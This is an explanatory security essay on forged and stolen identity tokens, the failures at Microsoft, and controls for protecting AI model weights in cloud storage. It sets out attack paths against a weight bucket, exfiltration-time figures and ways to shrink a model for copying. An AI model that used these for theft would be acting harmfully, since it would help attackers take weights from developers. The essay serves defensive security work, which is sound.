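The Cyber Safety Review Board compared Microsoft with Google, AWS and Oracle, and concluded that other providers "maintained security controls that Microsoft did not". Google redesigned its identity system after Operation Aurora targeted the company in 2009. It automated key rotation where it could, and relied as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them.

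A service that receives such a token looks up its identifier in the database. A forged token passes verification but has no entry, so the service refuses it. Microsoft's analysts made a similar comparison in 2023, but only after the State Department had complained. With a lookup, the comparison would have happened before the attackers read any mail.

The Board accepted that the database does not work for third-party relying parties. An outside website that offers "login with Microsoft" verifies the signature itself and cannot see Microsoft's internal records, so it would still accept forged tokens. A database does not prevent Golden SAML for the same reason, since the victim owns the identity provider and someone else owns the relying party. Even among a company's own services, the first service to receive the token has to do the lookup. Exchange Online issued its own tokens in return for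 Storm-0558's forged ones, and a check on those later tokens would have found nothing wrong.

AWS avoids bearer tokens for most requests that programs make to its cloud. Each customer's program has a secret, and derives a signing key from it in four steps:

1. *k*₁ = HMAC(secret, date)
2. *k*₂ = HMAC(*k*₁, region)
3. *k*₃ = HMAC(*k*₂, service)
4. *k*₄ = HMAC(*k*₃, a fixed text)

HMAC combines a key with a piece of text to make a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The program uses *k*₄ to compute a code for each request, and AWS, which has the same secret, repeats the calculation to check the code. An attacker who intercepts a request can at most repeat it for a few minutes, while one who steals *k*₄ can act for one customer, in one service and one region, for one day. Programs that use Oracle's cloud also sign their requests, with a private key.

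Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against signing tokens with shared secrets of this kind, because each pair of systems needs its own secret and replacing so many is complicated. They concede that the loss of one secret affects only the pair that shares it.

AWS's design offers no protection if the identity provider's key is stolen. In Reiner's demonstration of Golden SAML, AWS accepted a forged assertion and issued temporary credentials, which the attacker could use to sign requests as any customer would. The Board's comparison therefore shows that Microsoft's rivals had better protection against the theft of a cloud company's own keys, but it does little to show how their customers would fare if the customers' keys were stolen.

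### Tokens that only their owner can use

An identity provider can tie a token to the device that requested it. In the earlier example of the AI developer, the engineer's laptop would generate its own key pair, and the identity provider would write a fingerprint of the laptop's public key into the token. The laptop would then sign every request with its private key, and the storage service would check that the signing key matched the fingerprint. Malware that copied only the token could not use it from another machine.

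Binding a token to a device works well against stolen tokens but badly against forged ones, because someone with the signing key can write their own device's fingerprint into the token. The relying party can stop a forger only if it checks the device against a list from another source, such as a register of the company's laptops. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend device registration partly for this reason.

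Nor does it help against Midnight Blizzard's method. When an intruder has created an application, the application's tokens belong to the intruder's own machine.

### One library and short lifetimes

Storm-0558 could use a consumer key to get into work mail because developers wrongly assumed that a library made a certain check. A company can reduce this risk by having all its services use one library that makes every check. Microsoft has largely moved to such a library, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025).

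A shared library also spreads its faults to every service that uses it, as ruby-saml did, and does not help services that don't use it. A library would have prevented the Entra ID flaw Mollema found only if the older interface had used it and the library had compared the tenants named in both tokens.

Short token lifetimes help mainly against stolen tokens. They do little against Golden SAML or Storm-0558, because a forger can sign another token. Entra ID's default access token lifetime can slightly exceed NIST's one hour.

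A thief without the signing key may still outlast the limit by stealing a refresh token. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes an exercise in which a CISA team attacked organisations to test their defences. The team used a stolen refresh token to obtain a new credential for an application. The defenders focused on the user whose token was compromised, and the application credential kept working.

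Cancelling tokens early is also difficult. Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote that cutting off all of a user's access tokens may be technically impossible when relying parties make their decisions separately. They pointed to two draft internet standards that would make it easier. One lets an identity provider publish a list of token statuses for relying parties to consult. However, a forger with the signing key could presumably make a forged token refer to a valid token's entry in that list.

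### What Microsoft says it has changed

Under the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft has mostly worked on protecting keys. According to TechTarget, Microsoft said in September 2024 that it had finished moving the signing keys for Entra ID and consumer accounts, in both its public and US government clouds, to a service that generates, stores and automatically rotates them in hardware security modules. This addresses the Board's criticism of how Microsoft had managed the consumer key.

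The company then turned to the software that uses the keys. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reports that by April 2025 it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving Entra ID's. By November 2025 Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign for Entra ID. Microsoft counted five objectives as nearly complete in April 2025 and another 11 as having made significant progress. SecurityWeek also reported that the company had purged dormant tenants, the kind of tenant through which Midnight Blizzard got in.

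Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) opens by describing how attackers use advanced AI models to find and combine vulnerabilities faster. It warns that when defenders close one path, attackers move to the next, as Storm-0558 did after losing the consumer key.

All these figures come from Microsoft. Rob Joyce, who served on the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) of "significant effort by Microsoft" to improve its basic security, but that was a personal view, not an audit. Mollema's discovery in July 2025 is a better outside test, and it reflects less well on Microsoft because it came three months after the company reported that its shared library checked 90 percent of tokens. The percentage of tokens checked is a poor measure of the danger from the rest.

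### Signatures that resist quantum computers

The controls so far assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key. A large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public one, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 have added to the pressure to replace these algorithms. Stevens (2026) reports in *The Post-Quantum Transition, Protocol by Protocol* that NIST's final transition plan deprecates both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, whatever the key length. By "deprecated", NIST means that organisations may continue to use them at their own risk.

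Protecting tokens against quantum computers is in one respect less urgent than protecting encrypted messages. A spy can store an encrypted message today and read it when a quantum computer exists, but a token that expired years ago no longer grants access. An attacker has to break the signing key while relying parties still accept it, so rotating keys frequently also shortens the time available to break each one. Galluzzo told Fierce Network that an organisation's exposure to quantum computing depends on what it uses its keys for.

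NIST published a suitable signature standard, ML-DSA, in August 2024. Its main drawback for tokens is size:

| | RS256 with a 2,048-bit key | ML-DSA, smallest version |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 256 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Signature as written in a JSON Web Token | 342 characters | 3,227 characters |

Programs send an access token with every request, and web servers commonly refuse request headers longer than about 8,000 characters. Browsers limit a cookie to about 4,000, so a web application that keeps its token in a cookie would have little room left for the claims.

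An identity provider also cannot switch until its relying parties can verify the new signatures, and for a company like Microsoft these include millions of outside applications. In practice, it would have to support both old and new signatures for a time. The change protects a relying party only once that party stops accepting the old ones, because an attacker who could forge RS256 signatures would keep using RS256.

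### Fewer and smaller grants

Better key protection would have made no difference to Midnight Blizzard's intrusion, because Microsoft's own identity provider signed the tokens. Organisations also have to limit the permissions they have granted. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the final guidance makes cloud companies responsible for protecting signing keys, and customers responsible for access policies and reviewing permissions.

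A useful permission review covers programs as well as people. For each application, an administrator needs to know:

- what it can reach, and whether it can give permissions to itself or others;
- which tenant it is registered in, and how well that tenant protects its accounts;
- who owns it, who can add a credential to it, and when it last signed in.

If the outside reconstructions are right, the second point would have mattered most at Microsoft, because a review limited to applications registered in the corporate tenant would have missed one registered in the test tenant.

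Removing unused applications, their permissions and the accounts in empty test tenants is more reliable than reviewing them. Something may still depend on an application that seems unused, so administrators usually disable it for a while before deleting it.

Limits on user consent give narrower protection. Entra ID administrators can stop ordinary users from consenting to applications, or let them grant only low-risk permissions to applications from verified publishers. This is a good defence against consent phishing, and it might have blocked the step in which a new user account consented to Midnight Blizzard's applications. But if the old test application could grant permissions by itself, as Robbins thinks, limiting users would not have stopped the group.

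Some applications, such as ConnectWise's backup product, need broad access, but administrators can limit many others to particular mailboxes in Exchange Online. Storm-2949 failed twice in 2026, each time because it lacked a permission, which suggests that narrow grants slow intruders down.

Only administrators can change the list of trusted identity providers, so limiting their powers makes it harder for an attacker to add one. A review of privileged accounts should have found the unused Global Administrator account that let Storm-0501 do this. Organisations can also grant administrators their powers for only a few hours at a time and require a second person to approve any change to the list. An intruder who already has full control may be able to remove these obstacles, but would have to make further changes to do so.

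### Controls against the five cases

The first three controls in the table protect the signing key. They don't help in the cases in the last two columns, because no one stole a key in either.

| Control | Golden SAML | Storm-0558 | CVE-2025-55241 | Midnight Blizzard | Added identity provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Stops copying, but not misuse by an intruder on the server | Probably, if the key leaked from software | No | No | No |
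| Rotation every 90 days or less | Limits each theft | Yes, if the theft was in 2021 | No | No | No |
| Separate key for each tenant | No, since each victim already had its own | Limits each key to one tenant | No | No | No |
| Database of issued tokens | No | Yes, at Microsoft's own services | No | No | No |
| Tokens tied to a device | Only with a separate list of devices | Only with a separate list of devices | No | No | Only with a separate list of devices |
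| Shared validation library | No | Yes, if it checks key scope | Yes, if it compares tenants | No | No |
| One-hour tokens | No | No | No | No | No |
| Permission reviews, and removal of old applications, accounts and test tenants | No | No | No | Yes | Partly, by removing unused administrators |
| Limits on consent | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Second approval for changes to the trusted list | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless the intruder can switch it off |

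## Identity providers in front of model weights

A thief who copies a company's mail learns what was in it, but one who copies a model's weights can run the model indefinitely, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Replacing a key or withdrawing a grant does not undo the theft. In a report on securing weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $78 million to train and that a stolen copy could write a thousand words for less than a cent. Most measures that limit the damage after a mail theft come too late for weights, so a developer has to stop or slow the first copy.

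### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the supercomputers the company used to train its models in June 2024. OpenAI built them on Microsoft's Azure and used Entra ID as its identity provider. Anyone opening the storage that held unreleased weights had to authenticate through Azure.

OpenAI had also written its own service, AccessManager, to handle access requests. Several people had to approve a request to read weights, and the grant lapsed after a set period unless somebody renewed it. GPT-4 suggested specific roles so that researchers would not ask for broad ones, and people checked the suggestions. The research environment could send data only to a short list of internet destinations. OpenAI added that exceptions to its rules were sometimes vital for research.

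A year later, Anthropic described its own measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needed access to weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expired. Anthropic also used single sign-on for its internal systems and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held weights. In a shorter summary, Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls and called these outbound limits the control most specific to protecting weights.

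Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and some insiders, among others. It excluded state programmes that "specifically target us", and states were behind the SolarWinds, Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard intrusions. It also excluded insiders who have access to systems that process weights, or can request it, and a forger who signs in as one of them has the same access. Criminal gangs such as Storm-0501 were in scope.

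More recent statements mostly concern other matters. SecurityWeek reports that in 2026 OpenAI moved untrusted code, including code that its models write, into stronger sandboxes after finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level on OpenAI's scale for hacking ability. Stronger sandboxes limit what a program can reach, but not who may approve an engineer's request. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's staff use YubiKeys, a brand of physical security key, to protect against phishing. In a document about its partnerships with other countries, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" without explaining what the hardware does.

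Neither OpenAI's 2024 description nor Anthropic's 2025 one answers the questions that matter most if someone forges a token:

- Do the people who approve a request sign in through the same identity provider as the person who makes it?
- Does the identity provider check the physical key, or does the system that guards the weights check it?
- Do programs need approval as people do?
- Who can change the network rules, and how do they sign in?
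- How low are the outbound limits?

OpenAI sensibly withholds the details of its detection controls, but outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether either company would withstand a forged token.

### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

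| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its access measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, single sign-on | |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions | |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; access to weights only through restricted software | 2 |
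| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Limits on outbound data, enforced by hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production; supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

RAND treats forged tokens as a real danger to model weights. It cites the SolarWinds campaign as an example of attackers undermining an access control system, and warns that whoever compromises the authority behind credentials may gain far more access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' internal models, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If this outside estimate is right, those companies are not yet ready for the kind of group that broke into Microsoft.

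The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants AI developers to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, puts the weights in enclaves, which are isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connection. Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most closely vetted staff. The heads of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic contributed, though not every contributor endorses the whole draft.

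The draft's rules on identification cover AI accelerators, the chips that run models. For staff sign-ins, the draft relies on existing government standards. Where two sites connect, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a fault in one product does not expose the traffic. They do not extend that rule to identity providers, where a single fault can let an intruder act as any employee.

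### Five attacks on the bucket

The engineer in the earlier example works for a company that keeps a model's weights in a storage bucket. Here, the storage service is assumed to trust only the identity provider. The engineer has permanent permission to read the bucket, anyone on the internet can send the service a request, and the service will answer if the token passes its checks. For illustration, the weights take up one terabyte. RAND wrote in 2024 that leading models already reached terabytes.

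A thief who steals an engineer's access token has 60 to 90 minutes before it expires. Copying a terabyte in an hour takes about 2.2 gigabits per second, which a rented cloud server can manage. If the thief also has the engineer's refresh token, they can get new access tokens and copy the data more slowly.

An attacker who steals the signing key can pose as any engineer who can read the bucket that holds the weights, and can keep forging tokens until the key is replaced. A developer that runs AD FS can replace the key on its own, but one that relies on Entra ID alone has to wait for Microsoft.

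The operator of the lunch site gets in if the storage service does not check that the token was issued for the storage service, but fails if the service makes every check correctly.

In the bad grant case, the developer's backup program already has permission to read the bucket that holds the model weights. An intruder who can manage the program adds a credential to it and signs in as the program. Since the program copies the weights every night, a large download at two in the morning would look ordinary.

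To add an identity provider, the intruder needs administrator rights in the storage tenant. The intruder can then sign in as the engineer until somebody removes that provider from the trusted list.

All five can therefore succeed when the service trusts only the identity provider, and four succeed even if the service applies the whole acceptance rule correctly.

### When a further control helps

Developers add controls such as approval by colleagues because they expect some sign-ins to be false. Whether those controls help against a forger depends on a short argument:

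1. An access control decides on the basis of some evidence.
2. Someone who can make an identity provider's tokens can make them for any of its users, and can write in them that the user passed a second factor.
3. A control that asks only for such tokens will therefore accept a forger.
4. Someone who can change a control's settings can switch it off, and administrators usually sign in with tokens too.
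5. So a further control reliably stops a forger only if neither its evidence nor its settings depend on the same identity provider.

The second premise has a limit, because a forger can impersonate a colleague to the approval system but cannot stop the real colleague from noticing. If the system notifies each approver through a separate channel, the colleague may question an approval they never gave. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on someone reading the message before the copy finishes.

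The fourth premise is easy to overlook because it concerns how the system is set up, not how people sign in. OpenAI's private network connection, for instance, should stop a forger who presents a token from the open internet. But staff reached the research environment through a VPN, an encrypted connection into a private network. If the VPN also accepted Entra ID's tokens, the forger could get in that way, and a forger who impersonated a network administrator might remove the restriction altogether. OpenAI does not say how staff signed in to the VPN.

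Suppose an attacker has a one in 100 chance of gaining the ability to forge the provider's tokens, and a one in 100 chance of defeating a further control by some other means. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. If the further control accepts the same tokens, the chance of getting past both remains one in 100. Likewise, eight security layers that all accept the same provider's tokens amount to one layer against an attacker who can forge them.

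### Approval by two people

Two-person approval fails if an attacker can forge tokens from the identity provider that both people use to sign in. The attacker can sign in as an engineer to request access, then as a colleague to approve it.

Physical security keys do not stop an attacker who can forge tokens if the identity provider checks the keys, as it usually does. The attacker can state in the forged token that the check was passed, as with any other second factor.

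Security keys do stop the forger if the system that guards the weights checks them itself:

1. Each approver registers a physical key with that system in person. The system keeps the matching public key on its own list.
2. A request names the file, the machine that will receive it and the period of access.
3. Each approver's key signs that request.
4. The system checks both signatures against its own list and ignores what any token claims about them.

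The identity provider can still tell the system who is asking, but its word alone does not open the bucket.

This arrangement has weak points. If approvers can replace a lost key by signing in through the identity provider, the forger can get a key the same way. An impostor might also persuade a help desk to replace the key, as happened with second factors at Okta's customers. Most security keys have no screen, so malware on an approver's laptop could display one request while the key signed another. Approvers can also become careless if they see dozens of requests a day.

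Thiergart and colleagues mention a stricter option, split knowledge, in which two people each hold part of a secret. To split a decryption key *K*, the developer generates a random string of bits *A*, as long as *K*, and computes *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. One person keeps *A* and the other keeps *B*. Neither part alone reveals anything about *K*, but *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*. An intruder who tricks the approval software cannot get the key that way, because the software does not hold it. The developer still has to protect the machine where the two parts are combined.

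| Attack | Approval through the same identity provider | Approval with separately checked hardware keys |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | Stops a thief with only one person's token, unless an approval is already open | Stops it, unless an approval is already open |
| Token forged with a stolen key | Does not stop it | Stops it, unless an approval is already open |
| Missing test | Stops it, unless the approval system has the same fault | Stops it, if a separate system enforces the approval |
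| Bad grant to a program | Stops it only if programs need approval too | Stops it only if programs need approval too |
| Added identity provider | Does not stop it if the approval system trusts the same list | Stops it, unless the intruder can edit the list of approvers' keys |

An approval remains valid from when the colleagues agree until it expires, and a thief may be able to use it during that period. Naming the receiving machine in the request removes most of this risk, provided that the system verifies the machine.

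The bad grant is hardest to fix with approvals, because nobody wants to wake two people every night to approve a backup. This problem is likely to grow, because Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to run much of a developer's research, and a model signs in as a program and cannot touch a security key.

### Limits on outbound data

A limit on outbound data asks for no evidence of identity. It delays every copy equally, whether the person making it is a forger, a thief or a legitimate engineer. The time to copy *S* bytes at *r* bits per second is 8*S*/*r*, because a byte has eight bits. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits:

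| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

These figures are useful only in comparison with how long intruders go unnoticed. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. In six weeks at 1 megabit per second, it could have copied about 450 gigabytes, or less than half the model. The SolarWinds campaign came to light about eight months after the first poisoned update, long enough for two and a half copies at that rate. For one copy to take eight months, the limit would have to be about 0.4 megabits per second.

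The calculation assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance day and night, which should be easy to notice. The intruders at FireEye worked for about three hours and then stayed away for a week. On that schedule, copying a terabyte at 1 megabit per second would take about 14 years. Anthropic hopes its limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to copy weights before its staff notice.

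A thief may also be able to shrink the file. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding it to four makes the model somewhat worse but reduces the terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which can be sent out in 23 days at 1 megabit per second. The thief would have to run the rounding program next to the weights, which Thiergart and colleagues make difficult by allowing only tested and signed software inside an enclave.

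The limit has to apply to total outbound traffic. Ten exits at 1 megabit per second each would let a thief finish copying the weights in nine days, and a backup program with its own fast connection would let them finish in hours. The forger also must not be able to change the limit. If an administrator can raise it from a web page after signing in through the identity provider, so can anyone who forges that administrator's token. RAND's SL4 and the SL5 draft both call for enforcing the limit in hardware, which an intruder cannot change from a browser.

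The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Whether a limit is practical depends partly on what the system is for. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 uncompressed English words a second, enough for 400 people to receive 50 words a second each. That could suit a research group but not a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only final answers, without the model's intermediate reasoning, and concede that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

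### Decryption keys for verified machines

A developer can also encrypt the stored weights and release the decryption key to a machine only after verifying its identity. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published in May 2024, called for six new security measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, these include trusted computing for AI accelerators, which this method needs.

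The proof is called remote attestation. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it is loading and signs the hash with a key that the rest of the computer cannot read. A key server checks the signed hash against a list of approved software. If the hash matches, the server encrypts the key for the weights so that only that chip can read it. The weights reach the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally.

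With this arrangement, a thief who passes every check at the storage service downloads a file they cannot use. It also solves the backup problem, since the backup program can copy encrypted files without the key.

These protections don't help if the key server also accepts an ordinary token. In 2024 OpenAI kept secrets in key management services and limited access to them by role. That is normal practice, but if an Entra ID token grants access to the vault that holds a decryption key, an attacker who can forge the token can get into both the vault and the bucket. Storm-2949 got into a vault of secrets in a similar way, using a compromised employee's role.

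Attestation has limits of its own:

- A verified machine may still do an intruder's bidding. Someone who can submit jobs to it could ask it to write out the weights, so it must also refuse unapproved programs.
- Several approved operations can combine to leak data even if each is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues write that current hardware does not prevent this.
- Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the same draft, depend on the computer's main processor for part of their isolation, and their makers do not claim to resist physical attacks.
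- The chips accept any firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer's signing key becomes a very valuable target.

The last of these is the same problem Microsoft had with its consumer key, except that another company holds the key. The developer is still better off, because an attacker now has to compromise two unrelated companies. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, the broader technology, was the right next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use.

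### Whether thefts of mail are a guide

This reasoning rests on intrusions that mostly targeted email. A mailbox is small, holds obvious secrets and is reachable from the internet by design, while a model is one enormous file that few people need. State groups that read diplomats' email have not shown that they could copy out a terabyte without anyone noticing.

Model weights are larger than mail, which favours the defender only if the developer limits or watches outbound data. The difference in content does not help, because a storage service applies the same tests to a token as a mail service does, and a valid signature is no better proof of who is requesting the data. Attackers who abuse federation also take data other than mail. Storm-0501 copied a large company's cloud data in bulk after taking over its tenant.

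There is less evidence that anyone has used a forged token to take weights, and none of the intrusions described so far is known to have involved them. RAND counts one definite leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak required a false sign-in, because Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers released the other model.

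The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the risk is small, because such thefts may never become public. A victim might not notice a well-made forged token, and a company that did notice might keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of a known case is better evidence that developers have no past theft of this kind to learn from.

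### Easier ways to steal weights

An attacker may not need to forge anything. RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer, and forging credentials belongs to only one of its nine categories. The list, which Nevo repeats in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also includes bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and breaking in through a supplier. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger, and reported incidents at AI companies are consistent with this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, though reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

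This is a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on the identity provider. RAND makes the general point that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. But it is a poor reason to neglect independent controls, because most of them work against several kinds of attack:

- An outbound limit slows a bribed engineer as much as a forger, unless the engineer can carry a disk out of the building.
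- Separately checked approval means that an attacker has to corrupt two people.
- Encryption tied to verified machines protects the files even if a software flaw lets someone past the storage service.

A developer that doubts anyone will forge its tokens still has reason to build these. That doubt matters more when deciding how much to spend on protecting the signing key, for instance by moving it into dedicated hardware.

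### The risks of leaving a shared provider

A developer might run its own identity provider so that Microsoft's keys can't open its storage, but some SolarWinds victims that did this with AD FS had their own keys stolen. A large provider has more engineers and sees more attacks than any AI developer. RAND advises organisations at its lowest security level to rely on existing products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them. The best-funded AI developers are well above that level, but even Microsoft has found it hard to run an identity provider safely.

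A developer gains more by keeping the shared provider and adding a second, unrelated check that protects only the weights. That check might be the approval system described above or a small identity provider from another supplier. The developer must require both checks, because if either one is enough, the attacker's chance of getting in rises to 1.99 in 100 on the same illustrative odds, almost twice the chance with a single provider.

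Companies can end up with the second arrangement by accident. They add a spare provider so that staff can work when the main one is down, or keep an emergency account that skips the approvals. RAND was particularly concerned about such "break glass" access, which often belongs to legal or administrative staff and covers material that nobody else can open. A developer can avoid the problem by letting nobody read the weights while either system is down. For research storage, a few hours' delay is tolerable. A public service cannot stop so easily, but the machines that run it can keep the weights they have already loaded.
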